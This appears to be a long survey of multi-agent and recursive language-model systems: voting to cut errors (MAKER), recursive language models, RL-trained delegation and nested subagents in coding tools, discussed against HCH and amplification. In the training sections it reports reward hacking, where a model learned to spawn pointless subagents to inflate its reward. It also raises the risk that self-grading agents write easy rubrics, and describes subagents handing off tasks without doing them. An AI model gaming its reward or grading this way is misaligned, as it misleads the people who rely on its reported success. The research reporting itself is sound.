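### Steps that get harder in a longer task

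Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a starting number and a list of simple formulas to apply in order, each using the previous result. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

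Most of the difference for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, the error rate fell back to the level of the short task. So p can vary for the same model, and splitting a task can raise it. But Zhao took the starting value from an answer key, while a real chain has to check or trust the previous result.

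An agent's mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and add them to a running total over many turns. They then altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more errors when the record contained more errors. The effect also appeared in larger models, but it largely disappeared in models that reason at length before each answer.

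This is another argument for giving each call a fresh context, as weak HCH does. A fresh context protects a call only partly, because the question itself can contain a wrong result. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a chain, and it spread to the others one after another. In networks where each agent receives messages from several others, an agent becomes more likely to adopt the error with each repetition.

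The formula pⁿ also doesn't account for agents recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read records of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely than GPT-4 to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. The agents still struggled when their environment gave them no feedback that they had gone wrong.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used very small steps and voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, with any error counting as failure. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests by other researchers, models that wrote out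 the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

The MAKER system has each model call make a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not move it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call.

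At each step, the program keeps asking for answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree on one rival answer. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance that all s steps are right is this number to the power of s. To complete the whole task with probability t, the program needs the smallest whole number k for which

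k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

Suppose a model gets 99.8% of moves right. For a million moves and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 2.7, so k must be 3. The difference that each extra vote makes is enormous:

| Lead required (k) | Expected number of wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | About 2,100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
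| 3 | 0.008 | 99.2% |

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the same model would need a lead of 4 for a billion moves. A weaker model that gets one move in ten wrong would need a lead of 8 for a million moves.

Small steps keep the votes comparable. If each call made 1,000 moves, two calls would agree only if all 1,000 matched. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at 99.8% accuracy per move, each move would cost about seven times as much with 1,000 moves per call as with one, and about 400 times as much with 3,000.

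The third part of MAKER discards suspect answers, meaning those longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, before they count as votes. Meyerson and colleagues had first used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but found that format errors often came with confused reasoning. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of tokens.

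Discarding overly long answers hardly changed the average error rate, because there were so few of them, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such steps in the whole run. There were many more when formats were repaired and the length limit was generous, which means that the model tended to get certain positions wrong every time.

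The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, with k = 3, and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The first few votes settled almost every step, but step 10,241 took 18 votes. In many of the wrong votes, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. These votes contained the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted them as two candidates.

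The right answer won that vote, but the system could have failed on a slightly more confusing position. The formula works only while p is above one half. If the right move gets 40% of the votes at some step and a single wrong move gets the rest, the system picks the right move 23% of the time when it requires a lead of 3 votes and 2% when it requires a lead of 10. More voting then makes the error more likely, and one such step is enough to ruin the run.

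### Why the puzzle is a favourable case

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, each move was a step and the prompt supplied the strategy for choosing it, so nobody had to work out how to split the task. The researchers chose this design to test models' ability to carry out a plan separately from their ability to devise one. Their result therefore does not answer Wentworth's objection to HCH, which was that finding the split is the hard part.

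The puzzle also avoids the losses that affect orchestrators and their subagents, because the current position and the last move contain everything the next call needs. In Ought's relay, by contrast, players had to reconstruct the state of the work from long notes. Each step of the puzzle has exactly one right answer, so a program can compare votes by matching text. Because Meyerson and colleagues already knew the correct moves, they could measure p on a sample of steps and choose k before the run. Redesigning a company's website with an agent offers none of these advantages.

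A second experiment came closer to HCH. One kind of call split a multiplication into two simpler problems and stated how to combine the answers. Other calls voted on the proposed splits, and the system applied the same procedure to each part, down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, well above the same model working alone. The model chose its own splits here, but arithmetic is one of the easiest subjects to split, as Ought's example of 351 × 5019 shows. Meyerson and colleagues leave open-ended planning to future work, partly because two good plans rarely match exactly.

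### Checking a result before another call uses it

Checking each result once and repeating the step if the check fails takes less compute than voting. Asthana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems*, built a program that checks the output of each call against a required format. If something is missing, the program repeats the call with a description of the error. It stores a result for later calls only after the result passes.

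They compared this with a single long prompt and with a fixed sequence of the same calls. The two tasks were fixing three bugs in a small program and finding out why an online payment service had crashed. Real failures were rare, so they removed a field from one call's input to measure how much extra work recovery took.

| Design | Tokens for a normal run of the crash task | Extra tokens after one failure |
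|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 904 | 904 |
| Fixed sequence of five calls | 2,553 | 1,632 |
| Five calls with a check after each | 2,716 | 436 |

Splitting the task into a fixed sequence meant that recovery took more tokens, because the program had to repeat the failed call and the two calls after it. Checking each step caught the bad result before later calls used it, so the program repeated only one call. The design with checks uses fewer tokens than the single prompt only if about four such failures happen in one run. But compared with the fixed sequence, the checks save as many tokens as they use if there is one such failure in about every seven runs.

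The checks did not make the answers more accurate, because all three designs solved both tasks every time. A format check catches a missing field, but it would have let through BabyAGI's invented temperatures, which were correctly formatted. Checks work best when they test the model's output against something outside the model, such as a test suite or an official record.

### Teams of agents on the same budget

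Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of tasks, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (This Kim is not the lead author of the LLMCompiler paper.) They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, comparing five ways of organising the work with the same tools, prompts and overall budget. In the independent design, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralised design, agents debated with each other. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents.

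| Design | Average success (%) | Average turns per task | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3 | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated the larger factors in the last column from the tokens in the run logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures create. The factors are not ratios of failure rates: independent agents have a factor of 17.2, but they failed 63.0% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, which failed 53.4% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes 17.2 and 4.4 beside a theorem that a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The teams in the table had no more than four agents, so the theorem must concern a different quantity.

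The amplification factors also had no detectable effect in predicting success in a statistical model that included other features of each design, such as its success per turn. The safer conclusion is that checking the agents' work helps. For example, the orchestrator reduced the share of errors in which an agent overlooked an established fact to 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. But the checks used budget that a single agent could spend on the task itself, and on average the two effects cancelled out.

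The averages hide very large differences between tasks:

| Tasks | Single agent's success (%) | Change with independent agents (%) | Change with an orchestrator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57 | +81 |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35 | 0 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −11 | −1 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | −15 | −3 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +2 | −19 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70 | −50 |

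(The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.)

In the financial tasks, one agent could read news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could examine the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting tasks don't divide into separate parts like this. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. The orchestrator, by contrast, assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. The first two jobs were unnecessary because finding the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory.

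ADaPT did well on a similar crafting game because it split a task only after an attempt failed. The orchestrators in this study split every task, including ones a single agent could finish in three turns.

Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Gao and colleagues likewise found that teams help strong models less. But the rule has exceptions in both directions. Debating agents did 5.6% better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent was well above the threshold, and an orchestrator did worse than a single agent on the command-line tasks, where the single agent was well below it. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakens once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks.

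The study comes close to testing what Christiano and Habryka disagreed about in 2023, because it compares split and unsplit work with similar token budgets. Across all tasks and designs, the average effect of using several agents was −0.3%. Christiano had given a 50% chance that hiding part of the context from each call would obviously help. It helped a great deal on one of the six sets of tasks. Each attempt had only about 4,800 tokens, so the study provides little evidence about tasks that overflow a context window, where Anthropic found subagents most useful.

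### Reliability amplification

Christiano anticipated the problem of accumulating errors in 2016, in a post called *Reliability Amplification*. His example was a weak agent that fails 1% of the time. If amplification combines ten of its decisions and one bad decision is enough to spoil the result, the stronger agent fails almost 10% of the time. Distillation copies this less reliable agent, the next round combines ten of the copy's decisions, and after a few rounds the system almost always fails. Each round of amplification therefore needs a step that restores reliability.

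The step he proposed was redundancy. The simplest version is a majority vote among agents that each fail with some small probability ε. With three voters for each of n decisions, a round of amplification fails with probability of about

3nε²

This is an improvement only if ε is below 1/(3n), which is about 3.3% for ten decisions. An agent that starts with a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. One that starts at 5% rises to about 7% and then 13%. A designer can repeat the cycle as often as needed if the agent starts below the threshold, but each round increases the failure rate of an agent that starts above it.

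The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Christiano was considering agents that fail at random, for instance because of chance events in training, so a second agent would probably not fail in the same place. But if some feature of a question misleads one copy of a trained model, it will probably mislead every copy, as happened at step 10,241 of the Hanoi run. Christiano treated failures that depend on the input as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. He hoped to make the inputs that cause them rarer by breaking questions into pieces so small that few could mislead anyone.

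Meyerson and colleagues suggest making errors less alike by rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. Rewording can help when a prompt's exact wording causes an error, but not when the model has learned something false.

The same difficulty is most extreme in HCH, where asking the machine the same question three times produces the same answer three times, so voting achieves nothing. Hugh has to reach the answer by a second route. Suppose that while he is working out 351 × 5019, the machine gives 5,600 for 300 × 19, the mistake in Ought's multiplication example. If he then asks for 350 × 5019 and adds another 5,019, he gets 1,761,669, which does not match his first total.

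## Models that call themselves and models trained to delegate, late 2025–2026

An ordinary orchestrator has to read its material before dividing it, and it can start only a limited number of subagents because it writes out a separate request for each. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025, revised May 2026) avoids both limits by having the model write a program that makes the calls.

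A recursive language model is an ordinary language model in a scaffold that keeps the prompt out of the context window. The scaffold stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session, a running program to which the model can keep adding code. The model receives only a short description of the variable, such as its length and opening words. It then works in a loop:

1. The model writes code to search, print or cut up the text.
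2. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text and store the reply in another variable.
3. The scaffold runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever it prints.
4. When the model marks a variable as final, the scaffold returns its contents to the user.

The calls can run inside a loop, so a few lines of code can ask the same question about each of 3,000 entries. The program can also join stored replies into an answer longer than the model could write in a single response. The variables work much like Ought's pointers.

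### One question, 1,000 documents

Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 had to answer a question from 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times its context window. The question described a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and asked who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town's annual festival named after the stew.

GPT-5 guessed from general knowledge that the stew was Filipino. It wrote a keyword search for likely dishes and places, along with "festival" and "beauty pageant". The search took less than a fifth of a second and found a promising passage in one document. GPT-5's code passed that passage to a sub-call, which identified a likely winner. A second sub-call reread the document to confirm the year and the winner's full name, and a third removed the middle name. The answer was correct, and the run cost about eight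 cents.

The run was cheap because the sub-calls read only one document. The run depended on the keyword search, which would have failed if GPT-5 had guessed the wrong cuisine and the other words had been too common to narrow the results. The second sub-call could catch a misreading of the article but not a mistake in the article itself.

### What the sub-calls add

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task. The first is answering questions about large collections of code, and the second is solving puzzles like the one above using a set of 1,000 documents. In the third, OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list by meaning and then answer a question about the totals. In the fourth, OOLONG-Pairs, it must find every pair of users whose entries meet certain conditions.

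At depth 0 the model can run code but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, which Zhang and colleagues used by default, each sub-call is a plain model call that cannot run code or make further calls. From depth 2, the sub-calls are themselves recursive language models. GPT-5 was the root model, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls.

| Method | Code (%) | 1,000 documents (%) | OOLONG (%) | OOLONG-Pairs (%) |
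|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

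Performance on the first two tasks depended on keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode, which kept the text in a file, scored slightly higher than the depth-1 model on both. The compaction agent did worse, though it used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write its summaries.

Sub-calls mattered more on OOLONG. Keyword search can't reliably separate questions that ask for a person from those that ask for a place, so without sub-calls the root had to use crude rules. Deeper trees barely changed the score on OOLONG, where one question out of 50 is worth two points. They kept improving the score on OOLONG-Pairs, but that test has only 20 questions.

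At depth 1, the average cost per question ranged from 11 cents for the code questions to 99 cents for the document puzzles. Having GPT-5-mini read all 1,000 documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. The typical run cost less than a single GPT-5 call, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average.

These results support Christiano in his dispute with Habryka over whether it helps to show each call only part of the context. The OOLONG texts fit into GPT-5's context window, but the model still did better when sub-calls read them in pieces. On OOLONG-Pairs, however, most of the gain came from the ability to run code.

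### Hints about how to split

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that have short prompts but need long chains of dependent steps. They ran GPT-5.2 with and without written hints on how to split a problem.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone (%) | Alone, with hints (%) | Recursive model (%) | Recursive model, with hints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
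| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the recursive model did far worse than plain GPT-5.2 in mathematics and computer science. The hints were close to a written procedure for factored cognition. They told the root to do no mathematics itself, to have one sub-call list the parts of the problem and their dependencies, to send out each part with only the values it needs, and to check every answer before using it.

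People had worked out how to split the problems, and their hints made the method useful in the two subjects where it had failed. This supports Wentworth's view that finding the split is the hard part. The result also fits the advantage Wentworth granted AI systems over companies, since every later run can reuse the same instructions without extra work.

### Trees with more than one layer

Greater depth helped GPT-5, but results with other models were mixed. Zhang and colleagues repeated the main tests with Qwen3-Coder, an open model. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised its score on the document puzzles from 44.7% to 68.0% but lowered its OOLONG score from 48.0% to 26.0%. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, and at greater depth its sub-calls did too.

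Qwen3-Coder also tended to delegate too much, making a separate sub-call for every line, so Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, its program stored a complete list of pairs in a variable, but the model kept checking, rebuilt the list several times, and finally wrote out a wrong answer instead of returning the stored list.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the study with two other open models and compared depths 1 and 2.

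| Task | Model | Alone (%) | Depth 1 (%) | Depth 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact in a long text | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Find one fact in a long text | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

On the fact-finding task, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, the model was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of code to print the answer rather than the answer itself.

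Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so a five-point gap represents one question. DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG is also misleading, because the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Wang's texts had at most 65,536 tokens, half the length that Zhang and colleagues used, which probably explains why Kimi K2 did so well on its own. The replication is good evidence that recursion wastes time on tasks a model can do in one call, but weaker evidence about very long inputs.

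### How much recursion could save in theory

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues proved how much deep recursion can reduce the context that each call needs. In their model, a call can pause, start a child with its own context, and continue once the child has returned an answer. Paused calls wait in storage, so only the text of the call now running has to fit into the context window. Let S(n) be the longest such text allowed for an input of length n. If S(n) is at least n, then

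TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)))

The left side is the set of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set a recursive model can solve when no call exceeds a fixed multiple of S(n) tokens, with no limit on recursion depth or the number of calls. A model that wrote all its reasoning in one sequence would need a context roughly as long as the whole computation.

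A long computation can be split into small questions because each step depends on very little. In a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the program reads and changes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. A cell's contents after step t depend only on that cell and its two neighbours after step t − 1. A call can therefore answer the question "What is in cell i after step t?" by starting three child calls, one for each of those cells at the previous step. Each question is specified by two numbers, i and t, and in a trillion-step computation t needs only 40 binary digits.

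The theorem has practical limits. Each call's context must still hold any part of the input that the call needs to read, so recursion alone does not help a model find one sentence in a long book. Recursive language models avoid this problem by searching the stored text with code. The call tree may also have to be as deep as the computation is long, and calls repeat each other's work. With three children per call, a 20-step computation leads to about five billion calls but only 441 different questions. Storing answers for reuse would remove the repetition, but the basic model has no shared store.

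The result depends on deep recursion. Yang and colleagues proved that a single layer of calls can do no more than compaction, or repeated summarising. When contexts may grow polynomially with the length of the question, deep recursion can solve every problem in EXP, the class that earlier work linked to weak HCH. In both deep recursion and weak HCH, isolated workers exchange only short questions and answers. Yang and colleagues also trained models on logic puzzles and four-by-four Go, where recursion let the models follow longer searches with small contexts.

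### Full agents in place of bare calls

A depth-1 sub-call can only read what it receives and reply. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) replaces this sub-call with a full agent that can plan, open files, run code, search the web and start further agents, with a default depth limit of three. The parent writes a script that starts an agent for each entry or group of entries in a document and runs them all at once. Each agent works separately and writes its result to a shared file. Claude Code's dynamic workflows use scripts in a similar way.

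On 199 OOLONG questions about texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 59.2% when given the full text, 64.4% as a recursive language model, 71.8% in the coding agent Codex, and 81.4% with Lumer and colleagues' design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.8% with the same design. GPT-5 still did worse on long texts, scoring at least 86% on texts of up to 64,000 tokens but 53% to 80% on longer ones.

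Lumer and colleagues took the three lower GPT-5 scores from another team's paper and did not measure the cost of their own runs, so part of the lead may come from using more computation. They attribute the gap between their system and the recursive language model to the latter's lack of tools, including code execution. But the root in Zhang and colleagues' method runs code, and only the sub-calls lack tools. Lumer and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about how often the parent delegated. It states that every run started subagents but also lists runs in which the parent answered directly as a cause of lost marks.

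*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent better information about how to split a task. The paper tests this on AppWorld, which has 457 tools across nine simulated apps. Showing an agent all of them fills its context, while a shortlist may omit one it needs. TaReD arranges the tools in a tree, for example from commerce to shopping carts to a particular command. The agent looks only at the branches it needs and splits the task so that each part matches a group of tools.

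With GPT-5.6 Luna, TaReD completed 69.3% of the tasks. ReAct, a single loop, completed 51.3%, and ADaPT, which splits a task only after an attempt fails, completed 46.7%. When Mao and colleagues gave their own recursive design a fixed shortlist of tools, as the other methods had, it also scored 51.3%. Recursion did not help until the agent could find out what the tools could do. In HCH, Hugh knows from the start what his helpers can do, because they are copies of himself.

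### Rewarding an agent for its children's work

A small model gains little from being able to delegate if it hasn't been trained to do so. Lyu and colleagues found that letting an untrained four-billion-parameter model start copies of itself raised its score by less than four points on each of two benchmarks. In 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to teach models when and how to delegate.

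*Recursive Agent Optimization* trains a single model to fill every position in the tree. After each run, every agent receives a reward:

reward = its own success + λ × the share of its direct children that succeeded

Success is a number from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. Suppose λ is 0.4 and three of a parent's four children succeed. The parent earns 1.3 if it completes its own task and 0.3 if it fails. On crafting tasks, a program checks whether each agent made its item. On web research and questions about long transcripts, GPT-5-mini judges the subagents' work.

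Training then compares each agent's reward with the average reward of the root agents in other attempts at the same task, and makes the actions of agents that beat this average more likely. A child that does its job well therefore receives the same credit even if its parent wastes the result or the job was pointless.

The bonus depends on the share of subagents that succeed. If it depended on the number instead, a parent could fail its own task, start ten trivial subtasks that succeed and earn 4 points, compared with 1 point for finishing the task alone. In a test of this version, the model learned to start more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary work, and its success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. Christiano had hoped to avoid this kind of reward hacking by having an overseer reward actions that looked good on inspection.

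| Task | Single agent | Recursive agent | Time on tasks both completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting tasks | 20% | 88% | Recursive agent 2.5 times faster |
| Long transcripts (average score) | 0.20 | 0.32 | Recursive agent 14 times slower |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | Recursive agent 18 times slower |

Both agents were trained with reinforcement learning. The context window was large enough for every crafting task, so the recursive agent's lead on those tasks did not come from having extra context. It took almost three times as many steps as the single agent on the hard tasks that both completed, but it finished sooner because 84% of its delegations on crafting tasks ran in parallel. On web research, where each clue depends on the previous one, fewer than 2% ran in parallel.

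The trained agents also varied the depth of their trees. On the hardest crafting tasks they went up to 10 levels deep, although training had gone only six levels deep. On transcripts they nearly always used one layer of child agents, each reading a different part of the transcript. Wang's trouble with a second layer may therefore come more from a lack of training than from a limit of recursion.

### Agents that grade their own children

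Lyu and colleagues designed Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents to reward useful task splits and to rely less on outside judges. Before a child agent starts, its parent writes a short rubric of criteria whose weights add up to 1. Afterwards, another call to the same model scores the child from 0 to 1 on each criterion. The child's reward is the weighted average of these scores, or zero if it did not finish.

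For example, a parent that sends a child to fetch a key might weight bringing the key back at 0.7 and leaving other agents' things alone at 0.3. A child that brings the key but only half meets the second condition earns 0.85. The parent cannot change the rubric after it sees what the child did.

A model that grades itself could learn to write easy rubrics. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues copy the simulated world when the model delegates a subtask, then run that subtask several times. A program or an outside model judges which attempts succeeded, and the model is rewarded for its rubric only if the rubric scores the successes above the failures. The rubric's scores are used to train the child model, which does the subtask.

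Each decision to delegate receives a separate reward. If the whole task succeeds, the reward equals the fraction of the tree's leaves (agents without children) that lie below that delegation. In a tree with eight leaves, a delegation that led to six of them receives 0.75. If the task fails, every delegation receives zero. Because all leaves count equally, a branch can increase its share by splitting work into needless pieces. Lyu and colleagues suggest weighting leaves by importance in future.

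| Training method | Crafting (%) | Tasks in a shared world (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Recursive Agent Optimization* | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Rubrics, with no training in writing them | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Rubrics, with training in writing them | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained rubrics and a reward for delegation | 74.3 | 65.1 |

In the shared-world tasks, several agents act in the same simulated world, and their subtasks often depend on each other. On these tasks, learning to write good rubrics brought a larger gain than using rubrics without that training. The reward for delegation helped only on these tasks. The full method needed about 36,000 calls to an outside judge on them, compared with 148,000 for *Recursive Agent Optimization*. The evidence comes from one small model in two simulated worlds.

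### Kimi's agent swarm

The Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5, a commercial model, to manage a "swarm" of subagents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports that K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps in a run, and that its successor, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Part of the training signal penalises an orchestrator for starting subagents in parallel without making real progress.

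Kimi's tree has only one layer of subagents, and Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. *Recursive Agent Optimization* points out that the subagents ran on an older, fixed version of the model. The orchestrator therefore had to learn to use subagents that did not improve.

*SwarmBench* (2026) found that K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model it tested, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes this result to how well the orchestrator arranges the work, since subagents can wait for each other unnecessarily or repeat each other's tasks.

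### How this differs from amplification and distillation

In iterated amplification, a person splits each question for copies of a model and combines their answers. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* and Lyu and colleagues' method, copies of the same model also do the splitting and combining. Every node in the tree therefore works the same way, as in HCH, but with a model in place of the human.

In an experiment closer to distillation, Zhang and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate about 1,000 runs in which Qwen3-Coder had acted as the root of a recursive language model. Qwen3-8B's scores rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast. It learned to write the code that splits a task, but not to answer without splitting. Similarly, a second network in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiment learned to imitate the splitting program.

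| Method | What the model learns from | Who or what judges the work | What the trained model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Answers that H assembles from the replies of copies | H | Answers directly |
| Qwen3-8B experiment | A larger model's runs | Benchmark scores, used to discard runs that scored zero | Splits the task |
| *Recursive Agent Optimization* | Its own success and its children's | A program or GPT-5-mini | Splits the task if that helps |
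| Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents | Scores from rubrics, and the result of the whole task | The model itself, with outside checks on its rubrics | Splits the task if that helps |

For safety, the most important change is that the new methods rely on an external score instead of H's judgment. In Christiano and colleagues' transit example, no such score exists, so the model has to learn people's values from H. A score is easy to supply when the task is to make an item in a game, but for a transit system someone would have to decide in advance what counts as success.

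Factored cognition was also meant to consist of steps that people endorse. In these methods, training strengthens whatever way of splitting tasks leads to success, and nobody has to approve it. Agents still write their requests to each other in ordinary language, as Christiano predicted, so people can read them. But neither method rewards a parent agent for writing requests that a person would find clear or acceptable.

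### Did reinforcement learning succeed where amplification would not?

Wei Dai asked about the shift from amplification to reinforcement learning. It seemed to him that language models, even after training on nearly everything people have written, reason too poorly for iterated amplification to raise their abilities to arbitrary levels. This would explain why AI companies rely mainly on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. He wondered whether the fault lay in the models, in human reasoning or in reasoning itself. HCH would never have worked if the fault lay in human reasoning, and no reasoner could improve without limit just by repeating the process if it lay in reasoning itself.

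One participant thought developers could fix the models' weakness, but that HCH had a separate problem because reasoning cannot replace missing evidence. It often takes far less effort to go and look than to work something out. A tree of any size would fail to forecast the weather far ahead, because small measurement errors keep growing.

The same participant pointed out that reinforcement learning already contains something like amplification and distillation. A model takes a long time to work something out, and training teaches it to get there faster. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten. If it makes ten independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer, it will find a solution about 65% of the time. Training on the successful attempts then makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. The extra ability comes from repeated attempts and a reliable check,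 whereas in HCH it comes from splitting the question.

Another participant agreed but thought this method had limits, because a model must already have some sense of which approaches are promising. If it never succeeds, more attempts give it nothing to learn from. The participant thought the many checkable examples in mathematics and programming could raise this sense to somewhat above human level.

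In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, splitting a task can help with training because a child agent can earn a reward for completing an easy subtask even if the whole task fails. The recursive agent learned the crafting tasks faster than the single agent, even when both had enough context.

A third participant doubted that the two methods would give very different results, since both make a model more likely to produce successful answers. They also asked how iterated amplification would work in practice, and thought HCH shared a weakness with language models because its members exchange only text, whereas a person who thinks about a problem for longer keeps the intuitions they build up along the way. Yudkowsky had raised much the same objection in 2018.

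None of the experiments above trained the same model both ways, so they cannot show that iterated amplification would have failed. Their tasks also had answers that a program or another model could check, while Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks without such a check. For checkable tasks, developers had a simpler option that did not require a person to show the model how to split them.

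## Agent trees in coding tools, 2026

By mid-2026, programmers could run a tree of agents in an ordinary coding tool, without writing a scaffold or training a model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish fairly exact descriptions of what each new agent receives and returns. The designs differ in how deep a tree can grow, whether agents can message each other, and whether a model or a program decides what happens next.

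### Nested subagents in Claude Code

Subagents in Claude Code could not start subagents of their own until June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) allowed chains of up to five layers. It chose a limit "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". In July, Anthropic (2026) adjusted the controls several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Subagents become less likely to hand their whole task to another subagent |
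| 17 July | A session can start at most 200 subagents by default |
| 21 July | At most 20 subagents can run at once by default, and subagents cannot start others unless the user allows it |
| 24 July | Subagents can start others again, down to three layers by default |

In August, Anthropic removed the limit of 200 so that long sessions would not refuse new subagents.

The change of 7 July suggests that Claude Code had the same fault as ReDel, whose agents sometimes passed a task down a chain without doing any of it. A depth limit at least ends such a chain. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that an ordinary subagent in the lowest layer does not get the tool for starting others, so it has to do the work itself.

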